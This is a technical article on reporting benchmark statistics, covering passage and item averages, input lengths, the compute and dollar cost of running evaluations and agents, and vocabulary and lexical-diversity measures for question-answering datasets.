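If some passages come with many more questions than others, the average over passages differs from the average over items. Take nine passages of 200 tokens with two questions each, and one of 2,000 tokens with 30 questions. The average passage has 380 tokens. But 30 of the 48 items use the long passage, so the average item comes with 1,325 tokens of passage. In general, if passage *j* has length *Lⱼ* and *kⱼ* questions,

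average over passages = Σ*Lⱼ* / number of passages

average over items = Σ*kⱼLⱼ* / Σ*kⱼ*

The average over items measures how much a system has to read per question if it receives each question separately. The average over passages describes the collection of texts, and is closer to what a system reads if it can process a passage once and answer all its questions. Longer passages often give question writers more to ask about, so the average over items tends to be higher. Both can be computed with one line of code, and the table above has a row for each.

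Pooling several datasets raises a similar problem. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) combines four question-answering datasets and reports an overall mean of 1,481 tokens, with every item counted equally. A simple average of the four datasets' means would be higher, at 1,972, because the largest dataset has the shortest texts. Both averages are valid, so readers need to know which one the paper reports.

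### What counts as the passage

The same dataset name can refer to very different texts. These are average lengths for two widely used datasets:

| Source | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Dzendzik and colleagues | 7,312 tokens | 1,101 tokens |
| *Thinking as Compression* | 2,933 tokens | 1,402 tokens |
| *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) | 159 words | 897 words |
| *Magnifying What Matters*, LongBench version | – | 9,133 words |

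The difference between counting words and counting tokens explains a factor of perhaps 1.5, which may cover most of the spread in the first three figures for HotpotQA but cannot account for the factor of 46 for Natural Questions. Researchers using Natural Questions evidently gave their systems different amounts of text, from a paragraph to a whole page. The LongBench version of HotpotQA has passages ten times longer than the ordinary version, so a score on one is little help in predicting a score on the other.

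Quasar-T, a set of trivia questions, avoids the confusion because its two versions have separate names. Each question comes with retrieved web text, which averages 2,256 tokens in the short version and 7,373 in the long one, so the survey could list the two separately.

A dataset paper should state whether a passage is a paragraph, a whole document or a set of retrieved texts. For retrieved texts, it should also state how many there are per question, whether the reported length is for one text or all of them combined, and whether it includes irrelevant texts. If the benchmark lets each system do its own retrieval, the paper cannot give a passage length, but it can still report the size of the collection and the average length of its documents.

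### Length as a clue to the answer

The table in the procedure lists right and wrong options separately because length can reveal the answer. A question writer may add a qualification to the right option to make it strictly true, then write three short wrong ones. A system could then do well by choosing the longest option, without reading the passage or the question.

In the invented split, right options average seven tokens and wrong ones six. These means don't show how often the longest option is right. The direct check is to score a rule that always picks the longest option, counting length in characters to make ties rare and breaking any that remain at random. If the rule gets 4,100 of the 10,000 questions right, it scores 41%, where guessing would give 25%. The dataset's creators should also test a rule that picks the shortest option. Shuffling the options removes clues from their position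 but not their length, so the creators should rewrite the options or at least publish the 41% as a baseline.

GreekMMLU reports only the total length of all options together, as many papers would, and that figure cannot reveal a clue of this kind.

For yes/no questions and other fixed labels, comparing passage and question lengths under each label can show whether length helps predict the answer. If "yes" items tend to have shorter passages, the best length cut-off can be chosen on the training split and applied to the test split. For example, if answering "yes" only when the passage is under 115 words scores 66%, and always answering "yes" scores 52%, then using length alone raises the score by 14 points, and a model may have learned to do the same.

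### Does length affect scores?

Text length appears to have a small effect on scores when the texts are short. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) sorted the test items of two datasets by length and split each set into ten equal groups. They used SQuAD and MNLI, the second of which asks a system to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the scores of 125 models across the SQuAD groups and ten models across the MNLI groups, then repeated the comparison with random groups of the same size.

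When Kovatchev and Lease grouped the items by length, a model's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 100) had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between groups on both SQuAD and MNLI. The standard deviation was 1.2 on SQuAD and 1.0 on MNLI for random groups, and 12.5 and 21.0 for groups sorted by difficulty. Length did have some effect, since 22% of the scores on SQuAD and 31% on MNLI were outside the range expected from chance, compared with 5% for random groups. But it hardly affected the ranking of the models, which changed significantly in two of the ten SQuAD groups and none of the MNLI groups.

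SQuAD paragraphs average only 137 tokens, so even the longest tenth are short by today's standards. The result is a good reason not to worry about modest differences in length between two reading datasets, but it does not apply to inputs of 100,000 tokens.

Longer documents may also come with harder questions, as *Randomized YaRN* notes about LongBench v2, which uses real documents. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems, so that only the length changed. It also had the models recite each problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Across models and tasks, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

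Those results come from models that are now several generations old, and even then the models differed widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, GPT-4o's score on the exam questions fell by one point and Claude 3.5's fell by 67.6, while Gemini's score on school mathematics rose by 6.2 points.

Progress since then has been fast, and the best models are close to solving a test in which a model must find particular passages among eight similar ones in a long text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) shows GPT-5.4 scoring 97.3% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 79.3% between 128,000 and 256,000, and 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the longest range on what appears to be the same test, according to the developer Simon Willison.

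Other tasks still get harder with length. In GraphWalks, a model has to trace connections through a large network written out as text. Claude Mythos 5 scores 91.1 on its search task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia. On a simpler GraphWalks task, finding only the nodes that link directly to a given one, it scores 97.5 at a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder instead. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but all their scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose. For current models, length seems to matter mainly in combination with what the model has to do with the text.

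Every record in a dataset should include the length of its full input in characters, so that readers can group the scores of any current or future model by length without running a tokenizer. Where lengths vary widely, the paper should also give the number of items in each of a few ranges, such as 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 8,000 to 16,000. A benchmark with 500 items may have only a dozen in the top range, and a model's score on those would have a margin of error of more than 20 points.

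## Estimating computing needs from the reported figures

With the item counts and text lengths, a reader can estimate the computing a benchmark needs before running anything. If every item gets *R* runs,

total tokens = *R* × items × (average input + average output)

The average input is the mean length of the full input across all items. The output is everything the model writes, which may be a single letter or thousands of tokens of reasoning followed by an answer. One run on the invented test split from the earlier sections takes 10,000 items × 553 tokens = 5.53 million input tokens. If the model writes only the letter of its chosen option, the output adds about 10,000 tokens per run, and five runs take a total of about 27.7 million tokens.

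### From tokens to operations

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware needs to know how many arithmetic operations it will take. A model with *N* parameters uses each one about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so it performs about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about 6*N* per token, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly another 4*N*.

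operations to run a model ≈ 2*N* × tokens

operations to train a model ≈ 6*N* × tokens × passes through the data

Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these *N* is the number of active parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, lists Cohere's North Mini Code with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The model therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token, not 60 billion.

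Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. In a model with *L* layers of width *d*, attention adds an average of about 2*Lsd* operations per token for an input of *s* tokens, so it takes as many operations as everything else once *s* reaches *N*/(*Ld*). For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, that happens at about 61,000 tokens. Attention adds 0.2% to the total at 150 tokens and 12% at 7,300, but roughly triples it at 128,000. Many newer models restrict attention to part of the input, so for them 2*Lsd* is an upper limit.

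The computation attention needs for an input grows with the square of the input's length, so a few very long texts can account for most of the total. The mean of the squared lengths equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, which is another reason to report the standard deviation. In the invented split (mean 553, standard deviation 411), attention takes 55% more computation than it would if every input had the mean length. This hardly matters for such short texts, but it would for a benchmark of long documents.

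### SQuAD and Natural Questions

The next table gives this estimate for two datasets from the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The times assume one processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

| | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 108,000 | 323,000 |
| Tokens per question and passage | 11.4 + 137.1 = 148.5 | 9.4 + 7,312.1 = 7,321.5 |
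| Total input tokens | 16.0 million | 2.36 billion |
| Operations to run the model once | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations to train for one pass | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Time to run | 11 minutes | 26 hours |
| Time to train | 32 minutes | 79 hours |

Natural Questions has three times as many questions as SQuAD but requires processing about 147 times as many tokens. An estimate based only on question counts would be about half an hour for a run that takes more than a day.

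The lengths are in spaCy's word tokens. A language model's tokenizer would usually produce somewhat more tokens, but this would raise both totals by a similar proportion and have little effect on the ratio. The totals cover all splits, which suits someone who plans to train on the data. Testing a finished model on SQuAD's test split alone would take about a tenth as much.

A more important assumption is that the system rereads the passage for every question. If it could read each passage once and keep the result, SQuAD's original 23,215 paragraphs and 107,785 questions would come to only 4.4 million tokens. Natural Questions has almost as many passages as questions, so its total would fall only slightly, from 2.36 to 2.31 billion tokens, which is more than 500 times SQuAD's total.

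The table also assumes that the system reads whole Wikipedia pages. If it instead read the 159-word passages that some researchers use for Natural Questions, the total would be about 54 million tokens, only 3.4 times SQuAD's. The ratio between the two datasets can therefore range from about 3 to over 500, depending on what the system reads and whether it can reuse it.

### From tokens to prices

Most people who run a benchmark on a commercial model pay by the token, at separate rates for input and output:

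cost = *R* × items × (average input × input price + average output × output price)

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, asking the model every SQuAD question once would cost about $32 for input. The reference answers average 3.5 tokens, so answers of that length would add less than $4 for output. Natural Questions would cost about $4,730 for input and $530 for output.

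Input and output tokens need about the same number of operations, but a model has to produce its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. This is presumably part of why output costs five times as much as input.

Many companies also charge a third, much lower rate for *cached* input, which is text that the model has recently processed and whose intermediate results the company has kept. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 if they are cached. For a reading benchmark, caching helps when several questions share a passage and the passage comes first in the input. For agents, caching can be most of what makes a run affordable.

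### Reasoning and repeated calls

The reference answers were a reasonable guide to output length until a few years ago, but current models may write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If GPT-6.2 Sol wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each SQuAD question, the output would cost $2,160, and the whole run would cost about 60 times as much as one with short answers on the same dataset.

Measuring the dataset's text would not reveal those 2,000 tokens. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the model has found so far. On this account, a short question may need much more output than a long one.

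Output length also depends on the model. The news site The Decoder reported that, on the same ten tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 58 million output tokens, twice as many as its predecessor Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.2 produced 130 million. The two models cost similar amounts to run, $2,486 for Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2, because Anthropic charged more per token.

Agents add a further cost. An agent works in steps, and at each step the software sends the model the whole history so far, including its earlier actions and the results. If the first call contains *c* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens to the history, then *T* steps take

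total input = *Tc* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2

Suppose a task description and its tool instructions take 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300. If the model rereads all the earlier text at each step, a task of 50 steps takes 1.475 million input tokens but only 15,000 output tokens. A task of 100 steps takes 5.45 million input tokens, nearly four times as many. If a benchmark paper reported only the length of the task description, a reader using that figure to estimate computing needs would leave out more than 99% of the input.

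At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, the 50-step task costs $12.40 without caching. If the company caches everything the model has already processed, it charges the full rate for only 54,000 input tokens, and the task costs about $1.60, ignoring the fee some companies charge for cache storage. Papers on agent benchmarks should therefore report cached and uncached input tokens separately, because the total alone is not enough to estimate the cost.

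### What published evaluations have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provides the most detailed public record for agents. The project tests agents on many benchmarks with the same software. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens per attempt. They ran almost every combination only once, so these totals do not include the repeats needed to measure how much a model's results vary between runs.

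The next table shows the cost of one HAL run for seven of those benchmarks, from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). A run is one agent attempting every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO (programming problems) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |
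| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| GAIA (questions that need web search) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |

The number of tasks is a poor guide to cost here. USACO has six times as many tasks as the small version of SWE-bench but costs a third as much to run. The cost per task also varies between agents on the same benchmark, from $0.08 to $32 on SWE-bench. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once would cost about $1,630 at the median cost per task and about $16,000 at the highest.

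Part of this spread comes from the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that papers need to name both when they report a cost. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

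Raising a model's reasoning effort costs more, but in 21 of 36 comparisons it left accuracy the same or lowered it. Authors who report a cost should therefore state the effort setting, and it may be worth testing a cheaper setting too.

Since at least early 2025, Artificial Analysis has published costs for its Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks that it runs on every major model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that testing GPT-4o at that time cost $109 and testing o3-mini, a small reasoning model, cost $345. The company spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $430 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of at most $30 each. A year later, on a harder version of the index, testing GPT-5.2 cost $2,322 and testing Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,510, according to The Decoder.

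The current version of the index mainly tests agents. Artificial Analysis describes its design in enough detail to count the attempts. The index has nine benchmarks with 5,156 items in total, and because the company runs some of them three or five times, a full evaluation takes 6,252 attempts. About two thirds of these are single questions with no tools. The rest include 91 office tasks limited to 500 steps each and 657 business workflows limited to 50 steps each.

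For Claude Fable 5.2, those attempts took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The output was about 1% of the total and cost $11,000 at $40 per million tokens. The input would have cost about $226,000 at the full rate of $8 per million, but only about $4,500 if all of it had been cached at the 98% discount listed on the page. The total bill could therefore have been anywhere from about $15,500 to $237,000, depending on how much of the input was cached.

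The company gives Fable 5.2's average cost as $26.54 per task. This average weights each benchmark by its share of the index, so multiplying it by the number of attempts would not give the total bill. One set of 3,000 factual questions makes up nearly half of the attempts but only 15% of the weight in the average.

In June, Artificial Analysis had reported $3.25 per task for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model at the time, and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The June and October figures measure different things, so the eightfold increase for Anthropic's best model doesn't show that testing became eight times as expensive in five months. The June figure was simply the total cost divided by the number of tasks. In October, the company also added two benchmarks, upgraded three others and removed three (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

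### What authors should add

A paper on a benchmark should report what its authors measured when they ran it themselves. None of the eight agent papers in the audit described earlier did so, although their authors must have had usage records. For at least one named model, and preferably for a cheap one and an expensive one, they should state:

- the exact model version, the effort setting and the scaffold;
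- the mean and 95th percentile of uncached input, cached input and output tokens per attempt;
- the limits on steps, time and output length;
- the tokens that any grading model used, and its version;
- fees for tools, such as web search, and for the machines on which agents work;
- the number of attempts per item, including any that the authors repeated after a technical failure.

A paper might report its usage as follows, with figures invented for this example: "We ran Model A (high effort) three times on all 200 tasks, with limits of 100 steps and 60 minutes. On average, an attempt used 100,000 uncached input tokens, 1.1 million cached input tokens and 18,000 output tokens. Grading with Model B used 9,000 input and 600 output tokens per attempt. Web searches cost $0.10 per attempt."

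Readers can apply their own prices to these figures. If both models cost $2 per million uncached input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each attempt costs $0.60 for the agent, $0.024 for grading and $0.10 for searches. The 600 attempts then cost about $434. The example omits the 95th percentiles to save space, but they would help readers decide how much money to keep in reserve.

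Step limits matter because the cost of a stuck agent can grow very quickly. With the token counts from the 50-step example above, a 500-step task takes 127 million input tokens, 86 times as many as the 50-step task. The limit also affects the score, because an agent that needs more steps fails the task. Lowering it to save money therefore makes the benchmark slightly different.

Grading takes little compute in the invented example, but some benchmarks need more. GDP.pdf, a benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 grading criteria. Artificial Analysis runs each model on every task five times, which requires 6,375 judgements per model. For its office tasks, the company also has strong models compare submissions in pairs, so the compute needed for grading depends on the number of pairs.

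Machine costs are harder to report well. Ndzomga's figures cover only model fees, while HAL also needed hundreds of virtual machines. Running tasks in parallel cut the evaluation from weeks to hours, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that their recorded times for individual tasks may not be typical, because model companies limit how many requests a customer can make at once. A time per task is most useful if the paper also states how many tasks ran in parallel.

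The final bill will probably be higher than the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for after discovering that one scaffold for TAU-bench contained examples from the benchmark. Running 10 or 20 tasks first and reading the logs is a cheap way to catch such errors, and it provides token counts for a better estimate.

If a full run is too expensive for most users, authors can offer a smaller one. Ndzomga suggests keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the agents' rankings. It predicted their actual scores much less well, particularly for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, so the method is suitable for comparing agents but not for estimating their scores. Users need each task's pass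 rate to choose such a subset, and could use its token count to estimate how much money the subset saves.

### Dollar figures go out of date first

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different times. They found that this cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored as well for $0.0004 per question.

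At the average rate, a score that costs $1,000 to reach today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. A reader can't simply apply this average to an old paper's costs, because the rate varies. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold per year just after a model first reached a given level, but less than fivefold per year two years later. Costs also fell faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold per year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These figures are for reaching a fixed score with whichever model is cheapest, but a benchmark's users often want to test the best model available, which has become more expensive.

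Token counts stay useful longer than dollar figures because they do not depend on prices. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after its release, which made earlier dollar figures for o3 five times too high. Kapoor and colleagues made the prices in their leaderboard easy to update for this reason. They also found that the choice of unit changes which models look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best combinations of accuracy and usage on three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but on only one when it was measured in dollars.

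Token counts go out of date too, since a new model may have a different tokenizer or write twice as much as the old one. Dollar figures have the same problem, and they also go out of date when prices change. Readers who run an open model on their own hardware pay no price per token, but they can convert token counts into operations.

The counts need to be separate for each price category, because companies do not change all their prices by the same proportion. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices for ordinary input and output are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached input is 60% lower, down from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. For the 50-step task above, with caching, the cost falls from $2.71 to $1.60, or 41%. A reader with only the old total would apply the 20% cut and estimate $2.17.

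## Measuring vocabulary and question words

The 40,000 questions in bAbI, together with their stories, use 152 different lemmas. Dzendzik and colleagues report a vocabulary of 4,095,476 lemmas for ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions.

ARC's questions cannot contain that many words. By the survey's averages, a question with four answer options has about 41 tokens, or about 320,000 for the whole set. Even if every token were a different word, the questions would supply less than 8% of the reported vocabulary. The rest apparently comes from a large corpus of science sentences that accompanies ARC, since the survey treats each sentence as a passage. OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, has about 6,000 questions and 12,430 lemmas.

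If a dataset comes with a corpus, the paper should report vocabulary size both with and without it. Including the corpus is reasonable because a system may use it to look up facts, but the combined figure doesn't show how varied the questions themselves are.

Datasets with more questions tend to have larger vocabularies, but there are too many exceptions for readers to work out vocabulary size from the number of questions. Across the survey's datasets, the two have a Spearman correlation of 0.58, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. QAngaroo MedHop has only about 2,500 questions but 76,954 lemmas, because each question comes with more than 9,000 tokens of medical abstracts.

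### Choices that change the count

*Statistical properties of terms in information retrieval*, part of a textbook on search engines, shows how much the counts for one collection of Reuters news depend on the counting rule. Each row below adds a step to the row above it.

| Rule | Distinct terms | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as it stands | 484,494 | 197.9 million |
| Leave out numbers | 473,723 | 179.2 million |
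| Put all words in lower case | 391,523 | 179.2 million |
| Leave out the 150 most frequent words | 391,373 | 94.5 million |
| Reduce words to stems | 322,383 | 94.5 million |

The final vocabulary is a third smaller than the first. Lower-casing and stemming each removed about 17% of the remaining terms. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, so it merges "runs" with "run" but not "ran", and it may merge unrelated words such as "universe" and "university". A lemmatizer looks for the dictionary form, so it merges "ran" with "run" too. Stem counts and lemma counts are therefore not interchangeable, and the difference depends on the language. According to the textbook, a French lemmatizer shrinks a vocabulary much more than an English stemmer does, because French words have more forms.

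Leaving out the 150 most frequent words hardly changes the vocabulary size but removes 47% of the tokens, so the ratio of vocabulary size to tokens nearly doubles.

Numbers made up only 2% of the Reuters terms. In the survey's count, they make up 17% of the lemmas in DROP, where many questions require arithmetic, and 24.5% of those in Natural Questions. Web links make up another 12.2% of the Natural Questions vocabulary.

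For most English datasets, the following procedure should work:

- remove HTML tags and other markup from the released text;
- cut the text into words with a named tokenizer, and find the lemmas with a named lemmatizer;
- put the lemmas in lower case (only at this point, because lemmatizers use capital letters to recognise names);
- leave out punctuation and numbers, and report the distinct numbers separately;
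- count the distinct lemmas in the passages, in the questions and options, and in everything together;
- report the number of tokens that remain under the same rule.

A paper could report the vocabulary of the invented test split from the earlier sections like this: "The 500 passages contain 14,200 distinct lemmas in 180,000 word tokens (spaCy 3.8, en_core_web_sm, lower-cased, without punctuation or numbers)." The token count differs from the length table's because that table used a language model's tokenizer, which is unsuitable for counting words.

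Publishing the script is also worthwhile, because vocabulary figures can disagree even within one paper. The survey's table of dataset statistics lists a vocabulary of 53,628 for the Children's Book Test, in which a system fills in words missing from stories, but the counts in the survey's breakdown of vocabulary by word type add up to 33,506.

### Why longer texts have more words

A dataset's vocabulary grows as its creators add text, but more and more slowly. The usual formula for this is *Heaps' law*, also known as Herdan's law:

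V = kn^b

Here V is the number of distinct words, n is the number of tokens, and k and b are constants for a given collection and counting rule. For the Reuters collection, *Heaps' law* (2008), from the same textbook, gives k = 44 and b = 0.49. These values predict 38,323 distinct terms in the first 1,000,020 tokens, and the actual number was 38,365.

The exponent b is always below 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) cites values from 0.44 to 0.56 or even higher. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez, 2024) reports values between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each. At b = 0.6, a text ten times as long has about four times the vocabulary (10^0.6 ≈ 3.98), and one a hundred times as long has about 16 times.

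Vocabulary growth has no obvious end. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a language has a more or less fixed stock of grammatical words, such as "a" and "of", but new names and technical terms keep turning up. A large collection can therefore easily have more distinct words than the 600,000 or so that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines.

Quasar-T, with its short and long versions, offers a rough check on reading datasets. The long version has 3.27 times as much text and 1.98 times the vocabulary, so

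b = log(1.98)/log(3.27) ≈ 0.58

The same calculation for Quasar-S, whose questions are about software, gives only 0.42, so one dataset's exponent is not a safe guide to another's. The exponent may also change within a text. *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) adds a term that lets it vary with text length, and in some cases fall. It is fairly safe to estimate the vocabulary of part of a dataset from the whole, but not to predict the vocabulary of a much larger version.

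Vocabulary size depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Jurafsky and Martin's table of English collections lists about 38,000 distinct words in the million-word Brown corpus, but only 20,000 in 2.4 million words of telephone conversations.

### Comparing datasets of different sizes

The *type-token ratio*, V/n, is the oldest measure of how varied a text's words are. A type is a distinct word. Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence about a picnic by a pool has 16 words but only 14 types, because "the" occurs three times, so its ratio is 14/16, or 0.88.

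The ratio of vocabulary size to text length falls as a text gets longer. Under Heaps' law, it equals kn^(b−1) for a text of n words, where k and b are constants. With b = 0.6, a text ten times as long has a ratio only 40% as high. BoolQ and Natural Questions both use Wikipedia, but Natural Questions has about 1,500 times as much text and 74 times the vocabulary, so its ratio is 0.16%, compared with 3.2% for BoolQ. Heaps' law with b = 0.59 predicts about this 20-fold difference for two samples of similar text, so the difference is not evidence that BoolQ's language is more varied.

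The *Distinct* score, which some papers use to measure the variety of generated text, has the same defect. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that the score is essentially a type-token ratio for runs of words.

Researchers have tried to correct the ratio with square roots and logarithms, but according to *Words by the tail*, the only approach that has worked is to compare samples of a fixed size. Suppose dataset A has 40,000 lemmas in a million tokens and dataset B has 12,000 in 100,000, giving ratios of 4% and 12%. A script draws random passages from A until it has 100,000 tokens, counts the lemmas, repeats this 20 times and takes the average. If the average is 10,200, B's vocabulary is about 18% larger than A's at the same size, even though B's original ratio is three times as high.

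There is also a formula for this, which needs only the frequency of each word. If word *i* occurs *fᵢ* times in a text of N tokens, a random sample of m tokens should contain about

Σ[1 − (1 − m/N)^*fᵢ*]

different words. A word disappears from the sample only if every one of its occurrences does. In a sample of half the text, a word that occurs once has a 50% chance of surviving, and a word that occurs five times has a 97% chance. This idea is older than most of its rivals: Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, notes that an index unaffected by length has existed since the 1960s. The formula assumes that words are spread at random through the text. In practice a rare name often occurs several times in one passage and nowhere else, so the formula gives a somewhat higher count than drawing whole passages. For a dataset, whole passages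 are the better choice.

Readers could compare the vocabularies of any two datasets without downloading them if every paper reported vocabulary size at the same few token counts, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million, up to the size of the dataset.

### MATTR and MTLD

Two other measures avoid the effect of length by using short stretches of text. The *moving-average type-token ratio* (MATTR) uses a window of fixed size. *Measuring orthographic transparency and morphological-syllabic complexity in alphabetic orthographies* describes the procedure with a window of 500 words. A program computes the ratio for words 1 to 500, then for words 2 to 501, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results.

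The *measure of textual lexical diversity* (MTLD), which McCarthy and Jarvis (2010) tested in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, measures how many words it takes, on average, for the ratio of distinct words to total words to fall to a fixed threshold. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, gives the usual threshold as 0.72. The program reads forward until the ratio drops below the threshold, counts one stretch, and starts again from the next word. Words left over at the end count as a fraction of a stretch, according to how far their ratio has fallen. The program then divides the number of words in the text by the number of stretches, repeats the process from the end of the text backward, and averages the two results.

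Here is a text in the style of bAbI: "Daniel went to the kitchen. Mary went to the garden. Daniel went to the office. Mary went to the kitchen." It has 20 words in total but only eight distinct words.

- The type-token ratio is 0.70 after two sentences, 0.53 after three and 0.40 after four.
- MATTR with a window of ten words is 0.70 each time, because every window contains seven different words.
- For MTLD, the first eight words have a ratio of 6/8 = 0.75. The ninth ("the") lowers it to 6/9 = 0.67 and completes a stretch. The next stretch ends at the nineteenth word, with a ratio of 7/10. The last word has a ratio of 1, so it adds nothing. Two stretches in 20 words give 20/2 = 10, and reading backward gives 10 as well.

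If the last sentence is missing, MTLD rises to 15, because only one stretch is complete. *PSI-Bench* leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient to avoid such jumps. Most benchmark questions have between 5 and 20 tokens, so neither measure is much use for individual questions.

MATTR scores change with the window size, so they are comparable only when they use the same window. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* found windows from 17 to 100 words in earlier studies. A 100-word window is practical for benchmark passages, and the dataset paper should state how many passages were shorter than that.

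Papers should also state whether a figure is an average over texts or covers the whole dataset. *GHTM* (2025) reports an average type-token ratio of 62.96%, an MTLD of 94.43 and a MATTR of 0.7848 for a collection of Bengali texts. A large collection as a whole could not have a ratio near 63%, so this must be the average for individual texts. The lowest MATTR appears to be zero, which is impossible for a text that contains any words. Presumably some texts were empty or shorter than the window.

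McCarthy and Jarvis advise researchers to use several measures, which makes sense for studying how people write. The free *Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Lexical Diversity (TAALED)* computes both MATTR and MTLD. These two are less suited to a benchmark because they measure how often words repeat within a short stretch of text. A thousand well-written passages about one football club could score as high as a thousand passages on different subjects, even though the second set has a far larger vocabulary. The vocabulary of a fixed-size sample would reflect that difference, so it is more informative if a paper has room for only one measure.

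Vocabulary counts aren't comparable across languages, even when the samples are the same size. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues counted 2.8 million distinct words in 1.8 billion words of English tweets, 4.3 million in the same amount of Spanish and 13.3 million in Turkish, which builds long words out of many parts.

### Checking the word list for noise

A large vocabulary may come from rich language or from typing errors. To find out which, Dzendzik and colleagues checked every vocabulary with an English spelling dictionary and a language detection program. In 37 of the 60 datasets, these checks classed more than 10% of the words as non-English. They then looked at 200 random samples from some of these datasets.

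In HotpotQA and QAngaroo WikiHop, which use Wikipedia, 70–75% of the flagged words were names. Most of the rest were foreign words or borrowed terms, such as names of plants, and 1.5–3% were errors. In AmazonQA, where customers wrote the text, 67% of the flagged words were spelling or tokenization errors.

Flagged words make up 29.4% of HotpotQA's vocabulary and 16.8% of AmazonQA's. If the samples are representative, errors make up less than 1% of HotpotQA's vocabulary (29.4% × 3%) but about 11% of AmazonQA's (16.8% × 67%), so the share of flagged words alone is misleading. Dataset authors should therefore read a sample of the flagged words and report what they find. A sample of 200 words is large enough for this purpose, since a share of 67% then has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

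Most errors occur only once, but so do many real words. In the six collections that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues studied, between 40% and 62% of the distinct words occurred only once. A second count, of lemmas that occur at least five times, is much less sensitive to noise and takes one more line of code.

### What the figure tells users of current models

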